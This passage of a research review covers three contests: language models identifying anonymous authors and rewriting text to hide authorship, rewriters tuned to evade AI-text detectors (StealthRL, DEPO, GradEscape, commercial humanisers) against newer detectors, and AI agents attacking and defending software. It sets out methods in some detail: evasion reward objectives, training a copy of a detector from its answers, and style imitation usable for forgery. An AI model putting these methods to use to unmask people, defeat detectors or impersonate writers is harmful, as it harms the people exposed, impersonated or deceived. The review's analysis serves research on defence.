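An author can estimate the risk the same way, by asking a model how well it knows his name. A low rating suggests low risk only for that model at that setting. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it knew slightly when it was set to its highest reasoning effort. Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, had named the account behind only 17% of Reddit comments.

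The attack is more useful than the averages suggest because an attacker can use the models' confidence to discard doubtful answers. Fable 5.2 gave its answer a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of recent public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given a confidence of at least 80%. Narayanan's recogniser similarly withheld its weaker guesses.

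### How much rewriting helps

Desai and colleagues also tested a defence. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make its style harder to identify while keeping its meaning, and then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors. The "after" figures are averages over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Named by | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews, given by six researchers | Both models | about 41% | about 15% |
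| Published peer reviews | Both models | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |
| 34 stories by authors whom the model knew very well | Opus 5.5 | 32 of 34 | 27.5 of 34 |

Rewriting cut the risk of identification by almost two thirds for private reviews but hardly at all for papers and well-known novelists. This is probably because a review is about someone else's work, so much of the evidence comes from the reviewer's own style, whereas a paper's subject helps identify its authors however they word it. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named two researchers who work on the problem after seeing only five keywords per paper, and one of them was an author for 12% of the papers. It found an author for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story to Joyce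 Carol Oates because of the combination of its clipped sentences and its subject, and rewriting that preserves the meaning doesn't change the subject.

The table understates what a determined author could do. Argon was not trained against the naming model and received none of its guesses, although such guesses had made the 2024 loop work. The table may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Neither naming model had trained on rewritten texts, and Desai and colleagues did not report the test with Fable 5.2, their best model. The 15% was therefore measured before either side had adapted to the other.

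In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) present a program that gives a small language model five samples of an author's writing and has it describe the author's sentence length, punctuation, vocabulary and tone. The model then rewrites each new text to suppress those habits. They measured the risk of identification with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and here runs from 0 to 100.

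| Recogniser's F1 | Ten bloggers | Nine writers of Google reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 66 | 77 |
| Plain rewording | 37 | 29 |
| Rewriting in a neutral style, without a description of the author | 24 | 23 |
| Rewriting guided by the description | 26 | 21 |

Most of the protection came from asking for a neutral style. Adding a description of the author gave little further protection, though it preserved more of the content on the blogs. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a related method that moves each student's text towards the average style of a group of similar writers. Of three recognisers, the strongest lost the most accuracy.

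When the attacker trained a new recogniser on Khan and colleagues' rewritten reviews, F1 rose from 21 to 35, recovering about a quarter of the loss caused by the rewriting. Retraining recovered more against the disguising programs of 2022, about two thirds of the loss in one case and almost all of it in the other. This is a first sign that language models remove many of a writer's habits instead of covering them up. The evidence is thin because it comes from short reviews by nine people. An F1 of 35 is also still far above what guessing among nine people would give.

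A low score can also mean that the rewriter has damaged the text. Khan and colleagues admit that their measure can't fully separate hidden style from lost content, and the rewritten excerpt they print omits a blogger's request for new designs and colour schemes. On the same task, a second language model stayed much closer to the original blog posts, with a similarity of 0.82 against 0.70, but the recogniser's F1 on its output was 49, nearly twice as high as on the first model's.

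### Many texts from one account

Tests on single texts overstate how well rewriting protects an author, because an account usually has dozens of posts and an attacker can read them all together. More text helps the attacker just as it helps a detector of AI writing. Suppose each rewritten post still fits its true author 1.5 times as well as it fits anyone else. With 250 candidates, one such post raises the chance of identifying the author from 0.4% to 0.6%. If the clues in sixteen posts are independent, they multiply to about 657 to 1 and raise the chance to 73%.

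*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on unaltered Reddit comments. The true author was among an authorship recogniser's top eight guesses 2% of the time given one comment and 93% given 16.

Rewriting each post separately can even add a clue that links the posts. Suppose an author writes in a chatty style, and a program generates a formal version and a clipped version of each post. If the program always picks the version least like the original, it may pick the formal one every time. The posts would then resemble one another, though none would look like the author's usual writing, and anyone who identified the author of one could attribute the rest to the same person.

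Ma and colleagues therefore choose the versions together. Their program first summarises each post, so that less of the original wording survives, and has a language model write several new versions from the summary. It discards the half that are closest in style to the original. It then divides the account's posts into two bundles and, for each post, tries every remaining version in its bundle. The score to minimise is

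*α* × (similarity to the account's other bundle) − (1 − *α*) × (similarity to the nearest bundles from other accounts)

where *α* sets the weight of the two aims. Suppose *α* is one half. A formal version that makes the two bundles 0.8 similar, and the bundle 0.5 similar to its neighbours, scores 0.15. A clipped version with 0.6 for both scores 0, so the program picks the clipped one.

The test used 250 accounts. The attacker received one rewritten bundle and had to find the other bundle from the same account. Random guessing would place the correct bundle in the top eight 3% of the time. With a single Reddit post per bundle, the attacker did no better.

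| Method, with 16 blog posts per bundle | Right account among the top eight guesses |
|---|---|
| Versions chosen together | 61% |
| JAMDEC, which rewrites each post separately | 84% |
| KiP, which also rewrites each post separately | 94% |

When Ma and colleagues chose each version separately and kept everything else the same, the risk rose again as the bundles grew, while the quality of the text barely changed. So choosing the versions jointly is what helps, but it only slows the accumulation of evidence, and 61% is poor protection for anyone with 32 posts online.

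Ma and colleagues' program used a style-measuring model from the same family as the attacker's main recogniser, which could have made the defence look too good, so they added recognisers that the program had never used. One, which judged whether two Reddit bundles came from the same account, had an AUROC of 0.72 on texts chosen together, compared with 0.90 on output from JAMDEC and 0.84 on output from KiP. None of the attackers had trained on the program's output, and the researchers leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

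The method also assumes that the author can rewrite everything at once. Someone who posts every week can choose only the wording of the newest post, and others may already have collected the earlier ones. The attacker's costs are also lower. The 2024 anonymiser cost up to 3.5 cents per comment per round, so five rounds on 300 comments could have cost about $50. Lermen's agent searched for the person behind a whole account for $4 at most. Both prices have probably fallen since, but the defender still pays for every text, while the attacker pays only once per person.

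Ma and colleagues warn that when posts are rewritten to resemble those of accounts with a similar style, a recogniser may attribute them to one of those accounts, harming a bystander. A model can also imitate someone deliberately. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. For 45% of the 166 accounts that the model knew and had recognised from real comments, it mistook at least one of its own imitations for the real person's work. A forger could use this to attribute false statements to someone, as with a forged watermark, though the imitations were tested only on a model and may not fool people who know the person.

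### Refusals, access and lost meaning

AI companies could make their models refuse to identify people. In 2023 Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, though many of those refusals may have been reactions to sensitive topics in the comments. In 2026 Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused less than 2% of requests when Desai and colleagues used them through a programming interface. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the interface. A company can therefore make its model refuse much more often, but an attacker will use whichever route refuses least.

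An instruction to protect privacy works better. In Wen and Li's tests, it lowered the share of people whom the models named from 75% to 22%. But of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after the model had found it during its search, and 58% still gave details that set the person apart. An attacker could still identify many of these people by reading the search log or typing the description into a search engine.

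Refusals also depend on the model detecting what the user is doing. Lermen and colleagues doubt that it can, because their method consists of summarising, searching and comparing, which each look like ordinary work. Two of Wen and Li's five best set-ups used models that people can download and run themselves, so no company can monitor them for misuse.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can download posts, block automated collection and stop offering bulk copies. These measures make an attack that needs a pool of 89,000 accounts harder. Neither they nor deleting old posts can remove what a model has already learned. They may still protect people who have written little so far, because future models would be trained on less of their writing.

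Authors can also make themselves harder to identify by leaving out revealing details. Reviewers who cite their own papers are easier to identify. In Desai and colleagues' published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did so and 17% of the others. A reviewer loses little by leaving out a citation. But disguising the writing, even perfectly, gives almost no protection to an engineer who reports a fault that only four people knew about, because the fault itself narrows the list to four and the report can't leave it out.

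## Trained evasion tools against stronger detectors, 2025 and 2026

Rewriting a text can help an anonymous author stay hidden, but a student who rewrites a chatbot's essay to get past a detector is the attacker. The rewriting programs of 2023 gave such students limited help because nobody had tuned them against a detector. The detector RADAR, which Hu and colleagues trained alongside its own rewriter, still detected text that Dipper or GPT-3.5 had reworded. Since 2025, researchers have built rewriters that improve by checking their output against a detector. Detectors have improved too, and the reported results look contradictory. Papers on evasion report detection rates close to zero, while papers on detection report that the best systems catch 97% of AI text and wrongly flag about one human text in 10,000.

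### Rewriters tuned against a detector

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) describes an evasion method that needs no training. A language model rewords an AI-written text, and a detector scores the possible next words at each step. The program keeps the word that the detector rates as most human.

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a small model to rewrite text so that detectors would rate it as human. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs so that it produces more of them. The reward for each rewrite depended on how human two detectors rated it and how closely it resembled the original, with evasion weighted ten times as heavily as resemblance. Once trained, the model rewrites each text in one pass without needing a detector.

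That reward lets the model trade meaning for evasion. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, set a minimum for meaning instead. Their program, DEPO, solves

maximise the average of 1 − *P*(*y*), subject to the average of *S*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.85

where *P*(*y*) is the detector's probability that the rewrite *y* came from AI, and *S* scores its similarity to the original *x*. During training, the weight on similarity rises whenever the average falls below 0.85 and drops again once the average recovers.

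All three papers used MAGE, a benchmark of human and AI texts from many sources, which comes with its own detector. The table gives the share of AI texts this detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts.

| Tool | Tuned against | Original AI text | After plain rewording | After the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | OpenAI's 2019 classifier | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
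| Adversarial Paraphrasing | MAGE detector | 76.8% | 61.6% | 4.5% |
| StealthRL | OpenAI's 2019 classifier and Fast-DetectGPT | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| DEPO | MAGE detector | 92.2% | 72.4% | 4.3% |

Tuning against a detector lowers detection far more than plain rewording does, and it also works on detectors the tool has never used. StealthRL did not train against Binoculars, a detector that compares how two language models rate a text, yet it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 36.7% to 0.2%. Across eight detectors, Cheng and colleagues' tool cut detection rates by an average of 88% in relative terms when guided by OpenAI's classifier, compared with 30% for plain rewording. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn roughly the same picture of human writing, so text changed to look more human to one detector also looks more human to the others.

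DEPO's results only partly fit that explanation. Training it against the MAGE detector raised the share of texts that passed RADAR from 28% to only 36%, counting any score below 0.5 as a pass. Wang and colleagues then trained a second version against RADAR, and 95% of its rewrites passed RADAR. On the same collection of texts, only 19% of them passed the MAGE detector, compared with 86% for the version trained against that detector. So a rewriter mostly learns to exploit the weaknesses of the detector it was trained against, some of which other detectors share.

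Most of these detectors also did poorly on unaltered AI text. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's classifier caught 16% of it and RADAR 12%. Only the MAGE detector and two watermark detectors caught more than a third. A drop from 16% to zero matters little to a school that could not have relied on the detector anyway.

StealthRL's rewrites also overshoot. Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.055 on them, which means it rates the AI text as more human than a real human text in about 94 of 100 pairs. A checker who knew this could reverse the test and score 0.945, as was possible with DetectGPT after the rewriting of 2023. StealthRL removed the traces that the two detectors it was trained against rely on, but it left new ones. When Wang and colleagues retested it, RADAR flagged 99% of its rewrites, compared with 72% of the original AI texts.

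StealthRL damaged the text most. A language model rated the writing quality of its output at 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for plain rewording. Another model scored how well the original and the rewrite imply each other, and gave StealthRL 0.32 and plain rewording 0.97. Cheng and colleagues report a much smaller loss, with average quality ratings of about 4.5 for their tool and 4.75 for plain rewording. DEPO's similarity score of 0.857 was no worse than plain rewording's 0.854, and removing the minimum similarity requirement raised the share of texts that evaded detection only from 95.7% to 99.5%. By this measure, an evader can preserve the meaning and still evade detection almost as often. But the measure compares words in context, and one wrong date in a long text would hardly change it.

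### Commercial detectors that only answer queries

Companies that sell detectors usually show customers only a score. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects the detectors from evasion. When they had full access to a detector, they trained a rewriter on its gradient, the same signal used to make adversarial images. When they could only query a detector, they sent it 2,000 texts, trained a copy on its outputs and trained the rewriter against the copy. In their laboratory tests, this worked about 90% as well as full access.

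They then tried two commercial services. Sapling caught 97% to 100% of the AI texts before rewriting, depending on the collection, and 42% to 55% after. Scribbr's detection rate fell from 98–99% to 22–34%. The queries to Sapling cost about $10 for each collection. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.97, but did worse on automatic measures of fluency. These figures count a text as caught when it scores above 0.5, regardless of how many human texts also do, so they aren't comparable with the results at 1% false positives. Scribbr has since moved to stronger detectors.

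Meng and colleagues' rewriter has 139 million parameters, compared with 11 billion for Dipper, so it runs on an ordinary computer. Anybody who gets a copy can use it without contacting the detector. The attack therefore needs only one skilled person, and the detector's owner can't tell who is using the rewriter.

### Whether the facts survive

Most people who want to evade a detector buy a "humaniser", a service that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited 11 of these in the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. Their program checked whether each rewrite kept the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in the source text. Of the 33 sources, 20 contained at least one such detail. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the rewrites of those 20 texts changed or dropped at least one.

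The tools altered quoted phrases most, and ten of the 11 tools reworded at least 12 of the 15. Only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The others were things like sample sentences for a job application, where rewording matters less. The share of texts with a change to a number or name ranged from 11% to 58%, and it was at least 20% for ten of the tools. Each tool was tested on only 20 texts, too few to rank the tools reliably. Two AI systems checked the program's accuracy, but no person did.

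A buyer can't easily avoid altered details by choosing a less evasive tool. The tool whose output detectors rated most human altered details in 13 of the 20 texts, and the one whose output they rated least human did so in 11. Across all the tools, better evasion went with more lost details (a rank correlation of −0.46), but the uncertainty range runs from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no link. The errors aren't inevitable, since a 12-billion-parameter model that anyone can download kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in US government texts, although it reworded most of the quotations despite instructions not to.

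These errors also help the checker. A teacher who finds an invented quotation in an essay can raise it with the student without proving that AI wrote any of it.

### The detectors of 2026

Pangram's makers trained their commercial detector, a classifier, on millions of texts, repeatedly adding examples close to the boundary between human and AI writing. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) compared Pangram 4 with other detectors on 19 evaluations, in which each document was either entirely human or entirely AI. Pangram caught 97.3% of the AI documents and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the human ones. EditLens, the strongest detector already available to download, caught 81.8% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. ProseLens, a classifier the researchers trained themselves, caught 98.9% but wrongly flagged 0.7%.

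Rajendhran and colleagues also built IdeaLens, a detector that ignores wording. Another model first reduces each document to an outline of its content, and IdeaLens judges only the outline. It caught 91.1% of the AI documents with 0.6% false alarms. In principle it should resist rewriting, because a rewriter that has to keep the content leaves the outline intact.

IdeaLens, though, detects AI-generated ideas rather than AI-generated wording. When a model wrote from a detailed outline of a human document, Pangram 4 flagged 92% of the results and IdeaLens flagged 7%. When people wrote 50 stories by hand from AI outlines, Pangram flagged 8% and IdeaLens 68%. Which detector is right for a school depends on whether it counts using AI's wording or using AI's ideas as cheating.

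General-purpose models can meanwhile detect AI prose without special training. According to Desai and colleagues, a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI, which tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors. Desai and colleagues extended the test to 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, giving each model one document at a time with a prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram flagged none.

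Finding no errors in 9,687 texts is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 3,000, which is good enough for most schools. False alarms may be more common on new writing. Carbon flagged about four (0.5%) of 812 news articles that were published after the model's release and that Pangram had labelled human, though nobody can be sure that people wrote those four.

Among the 61 models with a general capability score, that score had a correlation of 0.94 with detection accuracy. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 judged both the prose and the ideas correctly 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. This also explains why earlier tests of prompted models were discouraging. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that their best prompted models had AUROCs of about 0.9, while small classifiers trained for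 the task reached at least 0.994. But the largest downloadable model they tested was about the size of Llama-2-13B, and the best overall was GPT-4o mini. Detection now seems to come with general capability, as finding software flaws did for Mythos Preview.

Pangram has ties to both of the studies that rate it highly. Bradley Emi, a co-author of Desai and colleagues' paper, works at Pangram Labs. Seven of the eight IdeaLens authors also worked on that paper, and IdeaLens was trained on web documents that Pangram had labelled. John Wieting, an author of both papers, works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The finding that Gemini equals Pangram is bad for Pangram's business, so Emi's involvement is no reason to doubt it. The larger concern is that Pangram's labels were treated as correct, so any mistakes in them would count in Pangram's favour.

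General models are also cheaper. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. In the game between the writer and the checker, making a deep check fourteen times cheaper at the same catch rate would cut the amount of AI text by the same factor. In a real school, however, much of the cost is the time teachers spend following up flags, and that cost hasn't fallen.

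### Why the results differ

The evasion papers mostly attacked detectors that were already old, and the benchmarks behind the high detection rates contain AI texts that nobody had tuned to evade Pangram or Gemini. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tests tuned text on a stronger detector. It uses an automated search to find a rewriting prompt that evades a given detector. On abstracts of scientific papers, Pangram 3.3.2 caught 96.0% of AI text from an ordinary prompt and 27.0% of the text from the tuned prompt. The researchers checked that the rewrites generally kept the content.

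A strong commercial detector can therefore fail against an evader who can test text on it. Ren and colleagues didn't test the later versions 4 and 4.1, which may do better. If the fine for being caught equals the profit from passing, a detector has to catch at least half of AI text to deter anyone, and a 27% detection rate is well below that. But most chatbot users never tune anything, so the 97% rate may describe the average case better.

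Detectors can miss AI text even when nobody is trying to evade them. After the release of GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of that model's outputs as AI or AI-assisted, while it remained almost perfect on older models. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which Pangram caught 3% of the output from models trained to match a particular author's style. Sadasivan and colleagues had expected attackers to use this method. It is probably the hardest kind of evasion to counter, since it imitates a person's writing instead of exploiting one detector's weaknesses.

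Most tests also ignore changes to human text. People run their drafts through grammar checkers, translate them and copy them from web pages that add stray characters. Suppose a detector gives human texts an average score of 2 and AI texts 4, and some alteration adds 3 to every score. If a test alters only the AI texts, it compares 7 with 2, and the detector appears to have improved. In use, the altered human texts would average 5, and a threshold between 2 and 4 would flag nearly all of them.

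Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. Altering only the AI text raised the AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration. When they altered the human text too, none of those 39 combinations showed a significant gain. On one of their two collections, RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when only the AI text was translated into another language and back. It fell to 0.554 when both kinds were translated, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Invisible characters produced the worst results. One simple detector flagged 98% of human texts that contained them, but only 1% when the text was cleaned first.

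Shill and Nandi also retested Dipper, the rewording program from 2023. It now raises the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, yet all nine catch fewer AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate than before. A school that chose a detector by its AUROC under attack would be misled about both the AI text it misses and the risk to innocent students. Swapping words for synonyms is harder to deal with because cleaning the text can't reverse it, and it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. The nine detectors don't include Pangram or any frontier model, so it is unclear how far the newest systems share these faults.

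| Study | Detectors | What the evader could use | Response by the detector | Human text altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Eight open ones, two of them for watermarks | Scores from one detector at every word | None | No |
| Ranganath and Ramesh | Four open ones | Scores from two detectors during training | None | No |
| Wang and colleagues (DEPO) | Five open ones | Scores from one detector during training | None | No |
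| Meng and colleagues | Their own, Sapling and Scribbr | Full access or 2,000 queries | Retraining, and rewording every text | Only when rewording every text |
| Ren and colleagues | Pangram 3.3.2 and their own | A detector to test prompts on | Adapting to each batch of texts | No, but they tested change over time |
| Shill and Nandi | Nine open ones | Nothing | Cleaning the text | Yes |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 and general models | Nothing | None | Some benchmarks include polished text |

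### What retraining recovers

The obvious response to a new evasion tool is to retrain the detector on the tool's output. Meng and colleagues tried this on their hardest case for the defender, a collection of news articles on which their rewriter evaded detection almost every time. Adding 200 of its rewrites to the detector's training data cut the evasion rate to 11%. They then trained a second rewriter by the same method, differing from the first only through the randomness of training, and the evasion rate rose to 71%.

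So the retrained detector had learned to recognise one rewriter's output but very little about rewriting in general. Similarly, in 2022, training a recogniser on Mutant-X's disguises had not helped against DS-PAN's. A detector's owner would have to gather examples from every new tool, while each evader only needs to run the training again. Combining three detectors into one at best halved the evasion rate, on one collection.

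Meng and colleagues' own defence uses a language model to reword every text, human or AI, before the detector reads it, both in training and in use. The detector then can't rely on small habits of expression that a rewriter could change. Evasion fell below 20% on the news articles and mostly below 10% elsewhere, but the detector also wrongly flagged more human writing as AI. These false alarms rose from 0.6% to 10% on one collection of question answers and from 15% to 64% on the news articles, which makes the detector useless there. The defence worked well only on academic writing, where false alarms rose from 1.2% to 1.8%, though the rewriter still evaded it more often there than on the other collections.

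Ren and colleagues propose updating the detector after evaders have finished their texts, since an evader can keep editing until his text passes a published detector. They retrain the detector on the texts it has to judge, a method called *test-time adaptation*. The method needs no labels for those texts because it assumes that many evaders use the same few tools and so produce similar texts.

In outline, the checker has a set *H* of texts that people certainly wrote and a batch *U* of new texts of unknown origin. The training looks for a classifier that will

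minimise the share of *U* labelled human, while labelling every text in *H* as human

Suppose people wrote 60% of the batch. Their texts resemble those in *H*, so the second condition forces the classifier to label them human, and the share labelled human can't fall below 60%. The other 40% differ in some way from everything in *H*. Labelling them AI lowers the share, so the classifier finds that difference even if nobody has seen the rewriting tool before.

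Pangram caught 27.0% of the texts, and this method caught 93.3% of the same texts. Training took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Evaders would also find it harder to prepare, because the final detector doesn't exist until the texts have arrived. They could still submit a text, see the verdict and submit again in a later batch, but each attempt would give the detector another example.

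The method needs a batch large enough to show a pattern, so it could work for a company that checks millions of texts but not for a teacher with 25 essays. It would also work less well if evaders used many different tools. It may mislabel an honest writer whose style differs from everything in *H*, because the classifier is rewarded for labelling that writer's text as AI. Changes in human writing over time can also cause errors. A method for estimating the share of AI writing, trained on abstracts from 2010, estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when it could have written almost none. Ren and colleagues deal with changes in human writing by reversing the roles and holding a set of known AI texts fixed instead, but that works only if AI writing isn't changing at the same time.

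### How many rounds anyone has run

None of these studies ran long enough to show a steady state. Meng and colleagues ran one attack, one retraining and one new attack, and Ren and colleagues ran an attack and an adaptation. RADAR's training in 2023 alternated between the two sides many times, but the same researchers controlled both. The 2004 spam experiment let both sides keep adapting, and it ended in a cycle.

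A proper test would let the evader and the detector retrain in turn, each with a fixed budget, until neither improved. It would report the detection rate at 1% false positives after every round, false alarms on human text that people had edited with the same tools, and how much of the content survived. Without such a test, whichever side adapts last in a paper appears to be winning.

There is some evidence about how such a test would go. The bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved makes detection impossible only if AI text becomes statistically the same as human text, and in Ren and colleagues' experiments the two were still very different. A detector with suitable training data could separate them almost perfectly, even on single sentences and even after tuned rewriting. For now, then, a detector that learns quickly enough can find differences in every round, and the contest depends on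 who adapts faster. Ren and colleagues don't expect this to be permanent. AI writing may move closer to human writing, and the detector also needs a supply of recent text that people certainly wrote. Such text has been hard to get since 2022, and getting it may now require paying writers and making sure they don't use AI.

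## Finding and repairing software flaws with the same AI, 2025 and 2026

Detectors of AI text and the people evading them mostly adapt in turns. Software security allows a more direct test, because copies of one model can attack and defend identical machines at the same time. Researchers ran such a test in 2025, and in 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published figures from using frontier models on its own code.

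### Fifteen minutes of attack and defence

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise breaking into computers. In each match, both teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran one attacking and one defending agent, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attacking agent knew only the address of the opponent's machine, while the defending agent had full control of its team's machine. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points whenever its services stopped responding.

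| What counted as success | Teams, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

On the first two rows, defence looks almost twice as easy as attack, and a gap that wide would arise by luck only about 2% of the time. Defence lost this lead once it also had to keep services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and either of the stricter kinds of defence, but this doesn't show that the two sides were equal. With only 46 teams, the attackers' lead over the strictest kind of defence could plausibly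 be anything from −4 to 30 percentage points.

Counting repairs was a poor measure in any case. In the match results, attackers got into the machines of 8 of the 25 teams that had repaired something, and of 5 of the 21 teams that had repaired nothing. Repairs may still have helped, because flaws that are easy for the defender to find are also easy for the attacker, and some attackers may have got in before the repair. But repairing one flaw doesn't keep out an attacker who uses another. Most machines survived because the attacker failed within 15 minutes, which is little evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker who has days.

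People also had to redirect the agents, and two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software. The larger problem now is that Claude Sonnet 4 is old.

Newer models can do far more. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. That shows what the model can do as an attacker, but testing the balance between attack and defence would require a second copy of the model to defend the network, as in the 2025 matches.

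### What it takes to deter an attacker

An attacker with time to spare can decide how hard to try, and a defender can influence that decision. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model this as a leader-follower game in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They mainly consider attacks on AI systems, such as instructions planted in a document that an AI assistant will read, but the game would also fit a race over any software flaw.

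The defender moves first and chooses two speeds. It finds flaws at rate *m*, and after a break-in it closes the hole at rate *μ*. The attacker sees both speeds and chooses an amount of effort *a*. He finds flaws at rate *ra*, where *r* is the rate that one unit of effort buys, so his chance of getting there first is *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). A break-in earns him *v* per unit of time and lasts 1/*μ* on average, and each unit of effort costs him *c* in advance. His average profit is therefore

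(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

The first bit of effort earns *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit and costs *c*. If the cost is at least as high as the earnings, the attacker does best to stay out. That happens when *mμ* is at least θ, where

θ = *vr*/*c*

Otherwise he adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, and at that point he succeeds with probability

1 − √(*mμ*/θ)

Suppose θ is 100 (with *v* at 100, and *r* and *c* at 1) and the rates are per year. An *m* of 4 then means the defender takes three months on average to find a given flaw.

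| Finding rate *m* | Repair rate *μ* | Attacker's effort | Chance of a break-in | Average days of access per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.3 | 70% | 28 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.7 | 40% | 16 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.4 | 15% | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.7 | 15% | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either speed cuts the chance of a break-in from 40% to 15%, but faster repair also halves the time a successful intruder has. The attacker gives up altogether when both speeds are 10, only a little above the 8 and 9 in the third row. In the first two rows, the attacker tries harder as the defender improves but succeeds less often, so a rise in attempts against a company doesn't show that its defences are getting worse.

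If both sides use a new AI model that doubles the rate at which they find flaws, *r* and *m* both double, θ doubles with them, and the formula still gives a 40% chance of a break-in. Equal gains in finding flaws cancel here, unlike in the 20-flaw program, where they favoured attack first and defence later. The defender benefits only if it also repairs faster. Doubling *μ* as well lowers the chance to 15%. But AI may also make the attacker's effort cheaper. If *c* halves while both sides find flaws twice as fast, the chance rises to 58%, and the defender has to double its repair rate to get back to 40%.

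A defender may reasonably choose not to deter attacks fully. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the budget that minimises total losses still leaves the attacker a one-in-three chance of breaking in. When the defender's best budget includes spending on both finding and repairing flaws faster, but stops short of deterrence, cheaper repair doesn't lower the chance of a break-in. The defender shifts money from finding to repairing, the product *mμ* stays the same, and the benefit comes entirely from shorter break-ins.

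The importance of repair depends on the assumption that an intruder earns money for as long as he stays. This assumption fits someone who is spying on a company or using its computers. But if a thief copies a customer database in an hour, it hardly matters to him whether the company closes the hole in two weeks or six, so only the finding rate counts against him. Majumdar and Chavan also chose their numbers for illustration and consider one flaw at a time, with a single attacker.

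### When a flaw attracts a crowd

In practice, one attacker's success attracts others. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, in which someone used hundreds of AI agents to attack recently disclosed flaws. The first break-in took under four hours, and the campaign reached at least 440 systems in 48 countries. In the paper's model, each active attacker attracts new ones at a steady rate while a flaw stays open, and leaves after exploiting it. Meanwhile, the defender has to discover the flaw and then queue it for repair.

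The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare repair capacity. Spare repair capacity is the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

| | Starting point | AI doubles both sides' rates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by the defender | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
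| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No finite average |

After the doubling, the chance that a flaw is still undiscovered at time *t* falls like *e*^(−0.5*t*), while the number of attackers using it grows like *e*^(0.55*t*). The second rate is larger, so the rarest and oldest flaws add more and more to the average. An ordinary flaw is still exploited only a limited number of times.

This example is harsher on defenders than the phrase "both sides double" suggests. Each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. The example doubles only the 0.4, which raises growth to 0.55, nearly four times as high. If attackers also finished their work and left twice as fast, growth would be 0.30, and the same formula would give an average of about 7 exploits, well below the original 34. Nobody has measured which case is closer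 to AI's actual effect. In a second version of the model, in which interest in a flaw fades with time, the average always stays finite. In every version, flaws left open for a long time cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

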